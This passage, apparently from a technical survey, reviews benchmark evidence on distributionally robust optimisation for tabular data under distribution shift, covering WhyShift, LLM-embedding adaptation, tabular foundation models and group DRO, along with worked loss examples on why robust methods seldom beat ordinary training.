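*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to census and traffic data. Its benchmark, WhyShift, compares 22 methods on seven shifts, with 200 combinations of settings per method. The table gives the loss of accuracy for a tuned boosted-tree model and the share of that loss due to conditional shift. The last column gives R², which measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across all methods and settings, with 1 meaning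 a perfect prediction.

| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
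| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the proportions of younger and older Californians, because none of the natural differences between places was mainly a covariate shift. They also examined 169 source-target pairs with losses above 8 points. In 87% of them, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the loss. (Their introduction puts the share of pairs due mainly to conditional shift at 80%.)

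The ranking of the methods varied across shifts. DRO methods were sensitive to their settings and varied widely in performance. Boosted trees were competitive but lost a lot of accuracy. When conditional shift was large, source accuracy was a poor predictor of target accuracy.

This seems to contradict the strong relationship that TableShift found, but part of the difference may come from how the two studies calculated the relationship. TableShift pooled 15 tasks, while WhyShift calculated R² separately for each shift. When tasks are pooled, a hard task could lower source and target accuracy for every model and so produce a correlation, even if source accuracy didn't help to choose among models on any one task.

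Adding one feature greatly reduced the drop in accuracy on the income task. Liu and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When they added a feature for how well each person spoke English, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. This was a single case study, but it shows how a missing variable can produce conditional shift. If English ability affects income and is distributed differently in the two places, people whose records are otherwise identical will have different chances of a high income in each place.

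#### The 2026 version

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* to eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 45 methods. They found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that accuracy depended more on the model (such as a neural network or boosted trees) and its tuning than on the uncertainty set or its radius.

This is strong evidence against expecting a standard set to improve accuracy on an unfamiliar table, but weaker evidence against sets built from information about a particular shift. A standard ball around California's data contains no information about whether the model will next be used in Puerto Rico or South Dakota, and switching from a KL ball to a chi-square ball does not add any.

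### Comparisons with pretrained models

Researchers have recently tested whether knowledge from outside the training data helps a model cope with a shift. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote each row of a table as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. Because the language model has learned what words such as "occupation" mean, its embeddings may help make up for variables missing from the table.

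Zeng and colleagues tested 7,650 shifts between American states on three census tasks. They compared the embeddings with methods that used the original features, including boosted trees and DRO with five uncertainty sets: KL, chi-square, CVaR, Wasserstein, and one that combines reweighting with movement. For every method, they could use 32 labelled target cases to choose the settings.

The table counts only shifts where the best method led the second-best by more than one percentage point. It gives the share of those shifts on which the embedding method came first, with and without further training on 32 target cases.

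| Task | Without target training | With target training |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Residential mobility | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The embedding method used ordinary training (ERM) with no uncertainty set, so on these tasks better information about the inputs helped more than a robust objective on the original features. Because Zeng and colleagues did not compare ERM with DRO on the same embeddings, their results don't show whether a robust objective would improve a pretrained model.

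Target data helped most under the largest conditional shifts. On the insurance task, further training on the 32 labelled cases from the new state improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 shifts, but by 5.4 points over the 500 hardest. A model can learn from these cases how outcomes depend on inputs in the new state, whereas a ball around the old data only allows for the possibility that this relationship has changed.

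*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes networks pretrained for tabular data. The following figures are averages over five datasets for methods that do not use the true group labels.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with ERM | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 72.9% | 46.0% |
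| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 72.8% | 46.0% |
| TabDPT (pretrained) | 72.6% | 46.2% |
| TabICL (pretrained) | 73.6% | 47.5% |

TabICL did best on both measures without a robust objective, but its worst accuracy was still below 50%. These are averages, and the results varied widely between datasets. On a dataset of bank customers, the ordinary neural network had a worst accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 40.4% for TabICL and 33.9% for XGBoost. The choice of model therefore changed the worst accuracy by about 8 points before any change of uncertainty set, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found.

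### Cases where a set helped

Uncertainty sets built from known groups have had the clearest successes. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether each of 47,621 people earns more than $50,000. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ERM, 3% with an ordinary DRO ball and 56% with group DRO. The ordinary ball did badly at every setting tested.

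The size of the improvement partly reflects how badly ERM did. Its average accuracy was 55%, while predicting the lower income for everyone would be about 75% accurate. Either the ERM model was poorly tuned, or the average gives equal weight to groups of very different sizes. The paper's own method, which also allows for uncertainty within each group, reached 61%. Its lead over group DRO is small compared with the reported variation of 4 to 6 points.

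Changing which distributions a divergence ball contains can also help. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) trains models to predict red wines' quality scores and tests them on white wines. Its marginal DRO method reweights cases by their inputs alone, while joint DRO also lets the weights depend on the scores.

When the data shifted from red wines to white, marginal DRO reduced the loss both overall and on the worst subpopulations, while joint DRO performed poorly. The test used the joint DRO loss to measure performance on the worst subpopulations, which if anything favoured joint DRO. The modellers tuned regularisation only on red wines, as they would have to for an unseen target. One pair of wine types is limited evidence, but the result supports choosing a smaller set that excludes unlikely shifts over a larger one that allows them all.

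Results on later data from the same setting are rarer. In WhyShift, the shift in insurance coverage from 2010 to 2017 was mainly a covariate shift, and source accuracy predicted target accuracy fairly well. Ordinary validation was therefore a better guide to accuracy in later years than to accuracy in a different state. The financial tests of maximin effects and of Guo's learned radius also used later data, but each covers a single market and provides little evidence about hospitals or supply chains.

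### Why are the gains often small?

#### The set does not know the direction of the shift

A robust model can predict poorly under a conditional shift even when the shift lies inside the ball. Suppose 60% of Californians with a certain record earn more than $50,000, but only 30% of people with the same record do in a new place. A modeller who wants to cover this change without knowing its direction might allow any rate from 30% to 90%.

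With cross-entropy loss, DRO minimises the worst-case loss by predicting a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the true rate is. ERM predicts 60% and has a loss of 0.79 in the new place, so DRO helps, though a model that knew the new rate would have a loss of only 0.61. If the rate had risen to 90% instead, ERM would have had a loss of 0.55 and DRO would have done worse.

WhyShift best supports this explanation, because it found that most large losses came from conditional shift and that recording one missing variable nearly removed one of those losses. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes building the set from changes the modeller expects in the task, instead of a ball around the training data. The method changes each training case in the most harmful way these expectations allow, then trains on the original and changed cases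 together. It can help only if the expected changes resemble the real ones.

#### The set is too large

Li and colleagues tested this explanation most directly in a simulated inventory problem, where overestimating the shift led DRO to order too much stock. TableShift's results are consistent with it, because robust methods lost accuracy on the old population. But the lower accuracy could also be due to neural networks that suit tabular data less well than trees do.

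Wang and colleagues found that the radius of the uncertainty set mattered less than the type of model and its tuning, and the ordinary DRO ball did badly on the Adult dataset at every setting. This suggests that the set's size is not the main problem, because if it were, choosing a better radius should bring a large improvement. Size may explain why DRO does worse than ERM on a particular task, but it doesn't explain why DRO so seldom does much better.

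#### The model fits every training case

The image experiments by Sagawa and colleagues support this explanation, because group DRO improved greatly once regularisation or early stopping prevented a perfect fit.

The explanation probably matters less for census data, because two people with the same recorded features can have different incomes, and no model can predict both correctly. A neural network may still fit most of the people whose records are unique, so it would help to know the DRO models' training accuracies.

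#### The modeller has no target data for tuning

In DomainBed, the choice of hyperparameters can matter a lot on a task built to reward ignoring colour. But even when hyperparameters were chosen using the test environments, none of group DRO, IRM or risk extrapolation beat ERM on average across all the datasets. Tuning therefore explains some failures on particular tasks better than it explains the overall result.

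Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the target was very useful, but a set that small gives imprecise accuracy estimates. With 32 cases and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 8 points, so the set can rule out a very bad model but cannot reliably choose between two whose accuracies differ by one point. Zeng and colleagues gave every method 32 validation cases from the target, and DRO on the original features still rarely came first on two of the three tasks.

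#### The target leaves little to gain

Liu and colleagues also examined older benchmarks in which the source and target are demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women. They measured relative regret, the percentage by which the source-trained model's error on the target exceeds the lowest error that any model of the same type could have there. For example, if these errors are 22% and 20%, the relative regret is 10%.

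Relative regret was small on the older benchmarks. The model trained on the largest group was already close to the best available model for the smallest group, so no choice of uncertainty set could have improved it much. Small regret cannot explain WhyShift's own results, because several of its shifts had much larger relative regrets. On those shifts, a better model for the target existed, but the modeller could not tell from the source data how to find it.

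### Does an average test a worst-case guarantee?

A defender of DRO can answer that most of these comparisons do not test its guarantee, which is that the loss on any target in the set will not exceed the worst-case risk. DRO can meet this guarantee and still have a higher loss than ERM on a typical target.

The income example shows that the method with the lower average loss can have the higher worst-case loss. Suppose a benchmark contains two places, one where the rate is 30% and one where it is 90%. ERM's average loss is 0.67 and DRO's is 0.69, so the benchmark ranks ERM first. But ERM's highest loss is 0.79, while DRO's is 0.69, which matches its worst-case guarantee. A lender or hospital that could not accept a loss of 0.79 would have reason to prefer DRO despite the ranking.

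Li and colleagues give a theoretical version of this point by comparing DRO with robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable loss instead of a radius. When a shift moves directly towards the worst case in a Wasserstein ball, DRO has the better bound if the modeller guesses the size of the shift correctly, overestimates it or underestimates it only slightly. They add that real shifts often go in other directions. DRO then sacrifices performance to protect against distributions that do not arise, so they advise against choosing a large radius just to ensure that the ball contains the target.

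Their inventory simulation also measured the cost that only 5% of demand outcomes exceeded. Robust satisficing generally did better than DRO on this measure, even in some cases where DRO was competitive on average cost. This is consistent with DRO's guarantee, which covers the average cost at the worst target rather than the cost of unlucky demand at one target. A modeller who worries about rare, expensive days therefore needs to account for them in the loss as well as the uncertainty set.

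The defence has limits, since the guarantee doesn't cover targets outside the set. A divergence ball around the training cases excludes any target containing a kind of case missing from the data, so it probably excludes many of the shifts in these benchmarks. Even for a target inside the set, the bound may be too high to be useful, as with the Wasserstein balls that left the forecast in the running example unchanged. Also, not all the tests rely on averages. The Adult experiment measured performance on the worst group, where an ordinary DRO ball did even worse than ERM.

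A fairer test would fix the uncertainty set before looking at the targets, use many targets, and report the highest losses as well as the average. It would also count the targets inside the set and check whether any of their losses exceeded the predicted worst case, allowing for sampling error. Eastwood and colleagues' wildlife camera experiment has some of these features, because it used many unseen cameras and measured the quantity their method was designed to reduce.
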